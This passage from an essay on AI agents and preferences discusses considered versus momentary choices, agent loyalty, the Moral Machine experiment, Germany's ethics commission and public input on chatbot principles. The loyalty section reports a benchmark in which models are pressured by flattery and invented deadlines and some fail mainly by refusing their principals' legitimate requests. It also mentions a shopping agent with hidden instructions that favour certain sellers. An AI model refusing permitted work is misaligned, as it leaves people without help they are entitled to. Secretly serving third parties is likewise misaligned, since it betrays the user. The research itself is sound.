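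In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason to distrust single choices. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons as they decide, and that limited time and attention affect how well they do this. A system that learns from people should therefore give more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. By that standard, the woman's program should get more weight than a refusal she made in five seconds.

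### Reasons to doubt the considered record

People may program their agents to do what looks good. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. This is a serious problem for surveys about hypothetical cars, but it is less serious with de Melo's participants, who had something to lose by programming a fair agent.

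Reflection can also be inaccurate. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important influence on when they wanted help, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. Effort had the strongest correlation (0.597), although people ranked it only slightly lower than urgency (an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.06). An agent built from these rankings would have given urgency far too much influence.

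Choices alone also can't show whether the mistake lies in direct play or in programming the agent. In the earlier example, a person with a social weight α of 0.25 refused to help in direct play but programmed an agent that helped, because programming lowered s, the pull of her own reward, from 1 to 0.6. Her choices depend only on the ratio α/s, which rose from 0.25 to about 0.42. Someone with α = 0.42 would make the same choices if s were 1 when she programmed and 1.67 when she played directly. Under the first description, programming makes her undervalue her own money by 40%, while under the second, direct play makes her overvalue it by two thirds. Calling the programmed choice the true one assumes the second description.

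Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who show that even researchers who prefer the simplest account of someone's behaviour can't rule out absurd ones, such as that the person is trying to get what they want least. Researchers therefore have to add some assumption about how people go wrong that doesn't come from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the forward-looking self has the person's "actual" preferences. They concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and they point out that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations. An experienced car dealer, for example, may recognise a bluff faster than she could write a rule for it.

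The comparison with Doritos also fails because the benefit goes to someone else. Someone who eats fewer crisps benefits later, so following their considered intention can be defended as good for them overall. The woman whose agent helps a stranger is 1 poorer and stays that way. The argument for following her program therefore has to be that she cares about strangers and her quick choices don't express it, which is harder to establish.

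She may also change her mind when she sees the result. Suppose her agent helps someone who refuses to help in return. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would judge the agent by whether she still supports what happened afterward, and she may well not. Ludwig and colleagues would ask what she would have chosen after careful thought with the information available at the time. Their standard seems fairer to an agent that deals with strangers, because under the other one, whether the same rule was right could depend on whom the agent happened to meet.

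The agent's maker also gains power by deciding whether a user's momentary choices or considered intentions count. A shopping company could send customers to its partners' more expensive goods and justify this by saying that, on reflection, people care about quality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that optimises for someone's current preferences may have an incentive to change them. They also note that people's values sometimes change without becoming better informed, so neither the old nor the new values are obviously the right target.

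People's considered choices aren't always kinder than their momentary ones. In RC Trust's four games, delegation lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer who follows whichever is more generous, people's programs or their direct play, isn't following anyone's intentions. That developer wants agents to help strangers, and should defend this openly. Ludwig and colleagues similarly object that nudges, which change how a choice is presented in order to steer people, rely on everyone erring in the same direction. A developer who raised every agent's α would be assuming that everyone is too selfish in the moment, but some people may be too generous.

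Whether an instruction counts as a considered intention depends on how people gave it, not only on whether they decided in advance. Most of Köbis's participants who set a dial between accuracy and profit also decided in advance, and they asked for some cheating. A vague instruction that hides the victim has little claim to be a considered intention, much less than a program written case by case with the costs to both sides in view.

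### Five possible objectives

The table applies five objectives to the woman in the helping game and to a car that must sacrifice either one passenger or ten pedestrians. The car minimises casualties if its α is at least 1/10.

| Objective | Helping game | Car | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal's payoff | Refuse | Protect the passenger | Americans who imagined a family member aboard preferred to buy this car | 56% of Dvorak's participants cooperated with another person in a prisoner's dilemma |
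| α inferred from direct play | Refuse | Unclear | The choices are real and cost money | Facebook users' quick choices differed from what they said they valued |
| α inferred from programming | Help | Minimise casualties, if α carries over | De Melo's drivers stayed more cooperative even when they could reprogram | Delegation lowered cooperation in RC Trust's prisoner's dilemma |
| The behaviour the principal wants from others' agents | Help | Minimise casualties | Americans gave this car as many points for other people's use as for morality | They gave it fewer points for their own use |
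| The equal-weighted sum of payoffs | Help | Minimise casualties | Americans' median answer on the most moral program was 85 out of 100 in this direction | GPT-5.1 experts told to care about the total charged ruinously low prices |

Everyone can understand the first objective, and it may be what people expect from an agent that sells their car. But used as a general rule, it gives many people an agent more selfish than they are.

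The second row is marked "unclear" because α could be high enough for the car case, which requires only 1/10. If the woman's own reward has its normal weight, her refusal shows only that α is below 1/3. Her program puts α at 1/3 or more, which would be enough for the car case if people weighed lives as they weigh small sums of money. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model of preferences learned in one context is unlikely to hold in others, and that such a model suits narrow tasks where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries.

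Under the fourth objective, each person's agent does what that person would like everyone else's agents to do. Selfish people also want others' agents to help, so this fair-sounding objective would make a selfish owner's agent spend the owner's money against their wishes. People's preferences about others' agents are better evidence of which common rule they might accept than of what they want from their own agents.

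The case for the equal-weighted sum rests partly on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person's preferences and the system's own satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, people have the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then it must maximise some weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a chooser who is equally likely to be any of the people affected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real people often have no complete ranking of their options, and that comparing utility between people needs a moral argument the theorem doesn't provide. A more ordinary objection is that few people would pay for an agent that gives their interests no more weight than the other party's.

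For an agent that serves one person, α inferred from programming looks like the best starting point, because it is based on that person's own choices, made without the reward in front of them. But we can't tell from those choices which record is mistaken, so this should be a presumption that the principal can easily overturn. The presumption also applies only to programs specific enough to show what they cost and whom they affect.

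### Loyalty to the principal

People want an agent to be loyal as well as to put the right weight on each side's payoff. Suppose a seller asks $15,000 for her car, would accept $12,000, and tells her agent to keep this minimum secret. An agent with α = 1 is indifferent between the two prices, so it has no reason to keep the secret, whereas a loyal agent would keep the secret even if it wished the buyer well.

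In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested this kind of loyalty in 13 language models. Each model received a briefing from a principal and then dealt with another party who flattered it, pressured it or invented deadlines. A model failed a run if it revealed a secret, gave in on the principal's position, hinted that the principal was eager, or refused a legitimate request. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs. Three failed in at least 53.6%, mostly because they refused their own principals' requests, such as for a summary of the principal's notes.

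Li and Shi tried to improve loyalty with a detailed prompt and with further training of smaller models. Both methods reduced leaks but increased refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers, so the company has a commercial interest in loyalty. The test gives a model no credit for treating the other side well, apart from protecting third parties' secrets.

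Agency law governs people who act for others and requires them to be loyal. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an agent may not exploit gaps or ambiguities in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. For example, a seller's instruction to "get me the best price you can" doesn't specify whether the agent should be fair to the buyer. If the developer has trained the agent to favor even splits, and the agent offers one, it uses that gap to benefit the buyer. If the seller would have wanted an even split on reflection, the agent can claim to be carrying out her intention, but it needs some evidence that she would have wanted one.

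The same duty would restrain a company that puts its own interests first. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers even when others charge less. It concludes that AI agents should be loyal to their principals unless that would break the law.

An agent's loyalty also has limits because other people rely on agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that if the law always favoured principals, they could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones. This would push costs onto others, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want general-purpose assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of simply satisfying preferences. Such an assistant understands its user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, but it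 also respects other people's values. It might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger, and refuse to do direct harm.

None of this requires an agent to help in the helping game. Refusing is legal, breaks no promise and leaves the other person where they started. A loyal agent should do what its principal wants, so it matters a great deal whether the principal's momentary choices or considered intentions show what that is. But a car that protects its passenger by driving into pedestrians harms people who never agreed to the risk, so the passenger's intentions, however carefully considered, have less authority in that case.

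### Asking when the records conflict

An agent can sometimes notice that its principal's actions don't match their words. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants divided a budget of coins among kinds of news and had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts. The researchers recorded a gap when someone gave low-quality news at most one coin but engaged with it anyway. An agent in the helping game could similarly note when its principal told it to help and then kept cancelling the help.

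The agent could ask the woman what she wants, but her answer may depend on when it asks. *Governing AI Agents* welcomes that some agents, such as AutoGPT, seek the user's consent before they act. But asking her at every encounter would put her back in direct play, and asking only during setup would mostly capture the preferences she has while programming the agent. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people both in the moment and again after they have seen the consequences, and predicts that their preferences will change over time.

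Some recent systems help people work out their views before an agent acts on them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), the user comments on varied examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model proposes features the user may care about and others they may have overlooked, and the user responds. The system then selects the case where the user's judgement is hardest to predict, and the user judges it. If one case has a 55% predicted chance of being acceptable and another has 90%, the system selects the first.

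Blair and colleagues tested this with 21 people who judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was respectful, and nine who judged self-driving-car dilemmas. The system predicted their judgements 9–12% more accurately than a similar one without the reflective dialogue. But participants made the test judgements straight after the dialogue and gave up nothing by making them. The result doesn't show that their views would last, or that they would accept an agent that followed those views if it left them worse off.

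Ludwig and colleagues suggest checking whether decisions are stable by showing a small random sample of users other information and other ways of framing the choice. They would take an unchanged decision as a sign of considered judgement, but they call the test imperfect because a person can be consistently wrong or stubborn.

For the woman in the helping game, these ideas could combine into a short procedure:

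1. At setup, she decides what the agent should do in several specific cases and sees what each decision costs her and gives the other person.
2. The agent follows these decisions. She can override it at any time, but it doesn't treat a single override as a new instruction.
3. After a month, it reports that it helped 40 strangers, which cost her 40 and gave them 120, and also how much she received from others. It asks whether she wants to continue.
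4. Some weeks later it asks again in different words. If her answers agree, it follows them, even if they are selfish.

Nobody has tested this procedure, and the company that makes the agent would still have influence because it writes the questions. Users would probably answer "Your agent gave away 40 this month. Stop this?" differently from "Your agent helped 40 people. Keep going?" An outside auditor could compare the answers to both versions.

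The woman's answers may also keep changing. She may have no settled intention for an agent to discover, because she values both her money and other people's welfare and has never decided between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant should then help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. But if she is asleep when the next stranger arrives, her agent must either help or refuse, following a default that someone else set.

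## Turning crowd preferences into rules for everyone's agents

One way to set an agent's default, or a rule that binds everyone's agents, is to ask many people and combine their answers. The result depends on who answers, which options they see, how their answers are combined and who has the authority to adopt the outcome. Self-driving cars are the best example, because researchers collected millions of opinions about them and built a program that makes decisions based on those opinions.

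### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine website went online in June 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" One group of up to five characters dies if the car stays on course, and another group dies if it swerves. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, about 17 per person.

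The scenes varied nine features, including how many characters would die, their age and sex, whether they were in the car or on the road, and whether they were crossing legally. The site combined the features at random so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered by itself.

Users most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to save young characters than old ones, so about three in four saved the young when they had to choose between the two. Users also favoured women over men and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. Their preference between pedestrians and passengers, the choice closest to the conflict between a car's owner and everyone else, was one of the weakest.

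The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one is mostly Latin America, plus France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A single program for all cars would therefore conflict with local opinion in some countries, while with local programs the weight given to an old person's life would change when a car crossed a border.

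These respondents chose to take part after finding a website that had gone viral. Awad and colleagues say the sample is probably close to the internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars, and that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If every answer counted equally, the most represented country would have over 4,000 times as much influence as the least represented one, mainly because the site was more popular there. Researchers can correct for this by weighting countries or age groups, but they can't add the views of people who never heard of the site, who may include many of the pedestrians that driverless cars will encounter.

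### From answers to a decision

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said the experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. But he and two colleagues also helped build a system that would act on them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes this system, which uses 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million of the site's users and works in three steps.

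1. It fits a model to each person. The model gives a weight to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls who die or whether the victims are passengers. Multiplying the features of an outcome by the weights and adding them up gives the outcome a score.
2. It averages each weight across all 1.3 million people.
3. In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score.

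The models allow for inconsistent answers. If two outcomes have the same score, the person is expected to choose each half the time. An outcome that scores one point higher should be chosen 84% of the time, and one that scores two points higher, 98% of the time. Someone who always saves the larger group therefore gets a large weight for the number of deaths, while someone who wavers gets a small one. When the system averages the weights, people who answer consistently have more influence than people who are torn, which may be reasonable but doesn't give everyone an equal vote.

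Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most common voting rules would select the outcome with the highest averaged score, so the car's designer doesn't have to choose among the rules. But the proof applies to the averaged model, and the averaging has already resolved most of the disagreement between people.

Noothigattu and colleagues also checked whether averaging gives the same result as a vote among the individual models. It did in 98.2% of test cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten. So averaging closely approximates one kind of vote, but that doesn't show whether the individual models are accurate or whether the vote should govern cars. In simulations, a group's models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per person and 92.4% after 100. The Moral Machine's users gave about 14 answers each. The researchers expect many of the errors to cancel out across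 a million people. Random errors would, but more users won't help if the site's design biases everyone's answers in the same direction.

They intended the system as a last resort for when the car can't avoid a crash and the law doesn't determine what it should do. Some of them also used the method for an everyday decision about which charity should receive a food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of a Pittsburgh non-profit called 412 Food Rescue. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the subject and were affected by the results, so their answers are a better basis for a rule than those of a large number of strangers playing a game.

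### How the method of combining changes the result

Suppose three people say they want their agents to give strangers a social weight α of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. An agent helps in the helping game if its α is at least 1/3.

| How the answers are combined | Result | What everyone's agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Average | α = 0.4 | Helps |
| Median (the middle answer) | α = 0.2 | Refuses |
| Majority vote on helping | 2 to 1 against | Refuses |

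The average lets one person with a strong view outvote two people with mild ones. It also rewards exaggeration. If the first two people both answer 0, the average falls to 0.3 and the agents refuse. Under the median, no single person can pull the result towards their own view by exaggerating. If the third person answers 1 instead of 0.9, for example, the median is still 0.2.

Removing losing options can also change the winner. Under the Borda count, a voter's last choice gets no points, the one above it gets one point, and so on. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half of the voters rank five options A, B, C, D, E and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. For each pair of voters, one from each half, A gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and D gets 1 + 4 = 5, so A wins. If B and C are not available, A gets 2 + 0 = 2 and D gets 1 + 2 = 3, so D wins, although nobody has changed their mind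 about A or D. Their own system avoids this problem because an option's averaged score doesn't depend on which other options are available.

Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its size would suggest, the concern behind *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose 70% of people want agents to care only about the total payoff and 30% want them to care only about equality. In each disputed case, one option raises the total by x and the other improves equality by y, where x and y are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that averages these preferences chooses equality only when 0.3y > 0.7x. That happens in 3/14 of cases, so the 30% get their way about 21% of the time. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would raise that to 30%, but then nobody could predict what an agent would do.

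### When equal treatment is an option

In the Moral Machine, users had to choose which group would die and couldn't say that a feature such as age shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how cars should be programmed. Half had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

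When people had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other feature except the number of lives, where most people still wanted to save more. In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also used features such as age and status.

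In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that only the first two options mentioned killing, when the third could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version with 843 Americans, describing the third option as the car deciding whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But for half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

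Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter. Users could put a slider in the middle to choose equality, and they did this most often for gender, fitness and social status, but they still favoured the young, the law-abiding and the larger group. Their choices in the game had favoured high-status characters, so the game seems to have recorded a status bias that they didn't want cars to act on.

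The sliders may have understated support for equality. Each one started at a position based on the user's earlier choices, and people tend to leave a slider near where they find it. The researchers found a similar pattern among people who had moved each slider, but even they may not have moved it far enough.

Both teams' evidence supports saving more lives and ignoring gender, fitness and status, but their findings on age differ. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users favoured the young. A government that wanted to follow public opinion on age would have to decide which question to ask, and that decision could determine the answer.

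Designers also influence the result by choosing which features to include. The Moral Machine didn't ask about race. Bigman and Gray suspect that forced choices between black and white characters could have revealed a racial bias, but they say such a result wouldn't mean people wanted racist cars. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that excluding race is itself an ethical choice. Almost everyone would agree with that choice, but the designers made it without a vote, so the system never relied on public preferences alone.

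### Germany's ethics commission

Germany used experts instead. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), chaired by a former constitutional judge. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the head of a consumer federation, the president of Germany's largest motoring club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. None came from an association of pedestrians or cyclists. The commission consulted other experts, test-drove automated cars and published 20 rules in June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine results appeared.

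Some of the rules match preferences the public later expressed in the Moral Machine experiment, such as the rule that cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. But the commission strictly prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, so a German car may not favour a child over an older person. Awad and colleagues say governments may have good reasons to reject the public's preference for sparing children, but will have to explain them and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child.

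The commission found it harder to decide whether a program may take the number of lives into account. It drew on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission thought programming might be different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Before an accident, a program that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in everyone's interest, including that of its eventual victims. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

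It therefore accepted that general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable". But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it couldn't agree on what should happen when several people are already in immediate danger. These positions are hard to combine in a program, because a car that minimises injuries over millions of trips will at some point steer towards one person instead of five.

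The vaccination argument also depends on every road user benefiting equally, which the commission's report doesn't show. Lone drivers may not benefit equally, just as they may not under the mandatory setting that Gogoll and Müller defend.

The commission set out two principles for conflicts between owners and strangers. The state can't require car users to sacrifice their lives for others, and people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. The second principle protects someone on a pavement from a car that would swerve into them to save its passenger. The principles are harder to apply to the commission's own example, in which children are playing on a hillside road and the only way to avoid them is to drive off a cliff. Sparing the children would kill the passenger, and saving the passenger could kill children who are arguably uninvolved.

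The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules two months later, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving required cars to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh lives by personal features. The public didn't vote on these rules, but voters can replace the parliament that passed the law. A company that loaded the Moral Machine's averages into its cars would have consulted far more people, but those people couldn't remove whoever made that decision.

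### Whether counting preferences can justify a rule

Several philosophers object to basing rules on the Moral Machine's results. John Harris denies that public agreement gives anyone moral permission to program a car to kill particular people. A majority may be prejudiced, about race for example. Hubert Etienne thinks the voting system built from the data is also a mistaken way to make ethical decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* notes that they don't equate credible decisions with ethical ones.

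Another objection is that democracies don't decide by counting preferences. Before an election or a vote in parliament, people can hear arguments, propose other options and form alliances, and afterwards they can hold someone responsible. A Moral Machine user clicked through a game alone, with no reason to think that the clicks might be counted as votes. Johannes Himmelreich argues that the main problem is political, because people reasonably disagree about ethics and a community has to work out which rules it may impose on members who think differently. Norbert Brändle and Michael Schmidt, applying the ideas of the philosopher John Rawls, want such rules to rest on public reasons, which people with different religions and philosophies could all accept.

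This test would rule out favouring executives over homeless people, because nobody could offer homeless people a reason they should accept. It is less decisive about age. Someone could argue, without relying on religious or sectarian beliefs, that a child has more years to lose and that everyone was once a child. An older person could reply that all citizens have an equal right to protection. Both reasons are public, so a community that accepts the test still needs a way to choose between them and may well end up voting.

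Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane defend a more limited use of surveys. They would treat public preferences as one input, set aside those that reflect prejudice or confusion, and compare the rest with ethical theories until the two fit together reasonably well. This avoids the worst result of simply counting votes, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which preferences are prejudiced. Experts could discard every answer they dislike and then cite the survey as support for a decision they had already made.

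One safeguard would be to publish the survey results before the experts meet and require the experts to explain each departure from those results. They could easily justify rejecting the preference based on social status, since the Moral Machine's own users disowned it when they set the sliders. Rejecting the preference for children would take a longer argument, which people could then judge.

### Which answer is the vote?

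The same person may also endorse one rule for other people's agents and want another for their own, as the surveys on buying a car suggested. Anyone counting votes first has to decide which of the two answers to count.

Suppose everyone cares only about their own payoff. The table shows how they would answer three possible ballot questions about the helping game and about a wasteful version in which the helper loses 4 and the other person gains only 3.

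| Question on the ballot | Helping costs 1 | Helping costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What should your own agent do? | Refuse | Refuse |
| What should other people's agents do? | Help | Help |
| What should every agent do, including yours? | Help | Refuse |

In the wasteful game, each person ends up with −1 if everyone helps and 0 if everyone refuses. The first question produces a rule that is bad for everyone in the ordinary game, because people answering it consider only what they would lose. The second produces a bad rule in the wasteful game, because people can demand sacrifices they won't have to make. Only the third produces the better rule in both games, so people should vote on that question when a rule will bind everyone.

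The Moral Machine's question, what the self-driving car should do, is closer to the second. Users weren't riding in the car or buying it, and they didn't have to accept their choices for themselves, so their answers are evidence of what they approve of but not of what they would agree to be bound by.

On average, the Americans surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues opposed a law requiring the sacrifice. If this was the right question to treat as a vote, they rejected the rule they considered moral. A clearer question might have changed their answers, but that would be a reason to ask again, not to use their moral judgements instead.

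The third question can also give a bad result when people aren't equally exposed to the risk. Suppose 60 people drive and 40 only walk. A rule that cars must protect their passengers lowers each driver's risk by 1 unit and raises each pedestrian's by 3. The rule passes by 60 votes to 40, although it adds 120 units of risk and removes only 60. If people voted without knowing whether they would drive or walk, each would expect the rule to raise their risk by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units and would reject it. Since people do know whether they drive, a legal limit such as the German protection for uninvolved people may be more reliable than asking drivers to imagine that they don't know.

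Some people may accept a rule only if it binds enough others, as de Melo's four-driver experiment suggested. Voters could state on a ballot what share of other agents would have to follow a rule before they would accept it. If 70% of voters named a share of 70% or less, the rule could start with those voters, and all their conditions would be met. But the rule wouldn't bind the other 30%, so anyone who expected it to pass could stay out and still benefit.

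### Public input on language models

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models. They commonly show raters two answers, record which one they prefer, and fit a single scoring model to all the choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when raters disagree for reasons that aren't in the data, this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. The choice of raters and of the answers they compare therefore affects the result, even though the developer may never have meant to hold a vote. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should therefore use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine the answers.

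In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Moral Machine users, by contrast, could not write their own options. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that had broad support. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those the company had written, and the model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's version.

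The project used Polis, a voting platform that groups people who tend to vote alike and can then look for statements that every group supports. One way to find these statements is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 80% of the voters and another has 20%.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All voters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
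| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A wins on a simple count, but B wins on the product. The product protects the small group, but it also lets a small group block a principle that most people want, even if that group's reasons are bad.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others. In both projects, the company decided what to ask and what to do with the results, so the public's role was advisory.

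When people vote on general principles for a chatbot, it is also unclear which side of a deal they have in mind. Someone could sincerely support both "the AI should get its user the best result" and "the AI should treat everyone fairly" because they picture their own agent when reading the first and somebody else's when reading the second. An agent selling a used car can't fully follow both. A more useful ballot would describe the sale, specify that the buyer's and seller's agents will follow the same rule, and ask whether an agent may invent a rival bidder. People who expect to buy and sell about equally often would then have to consider both what they could gain from the bluff and what they could lose when someone else's agent used it.
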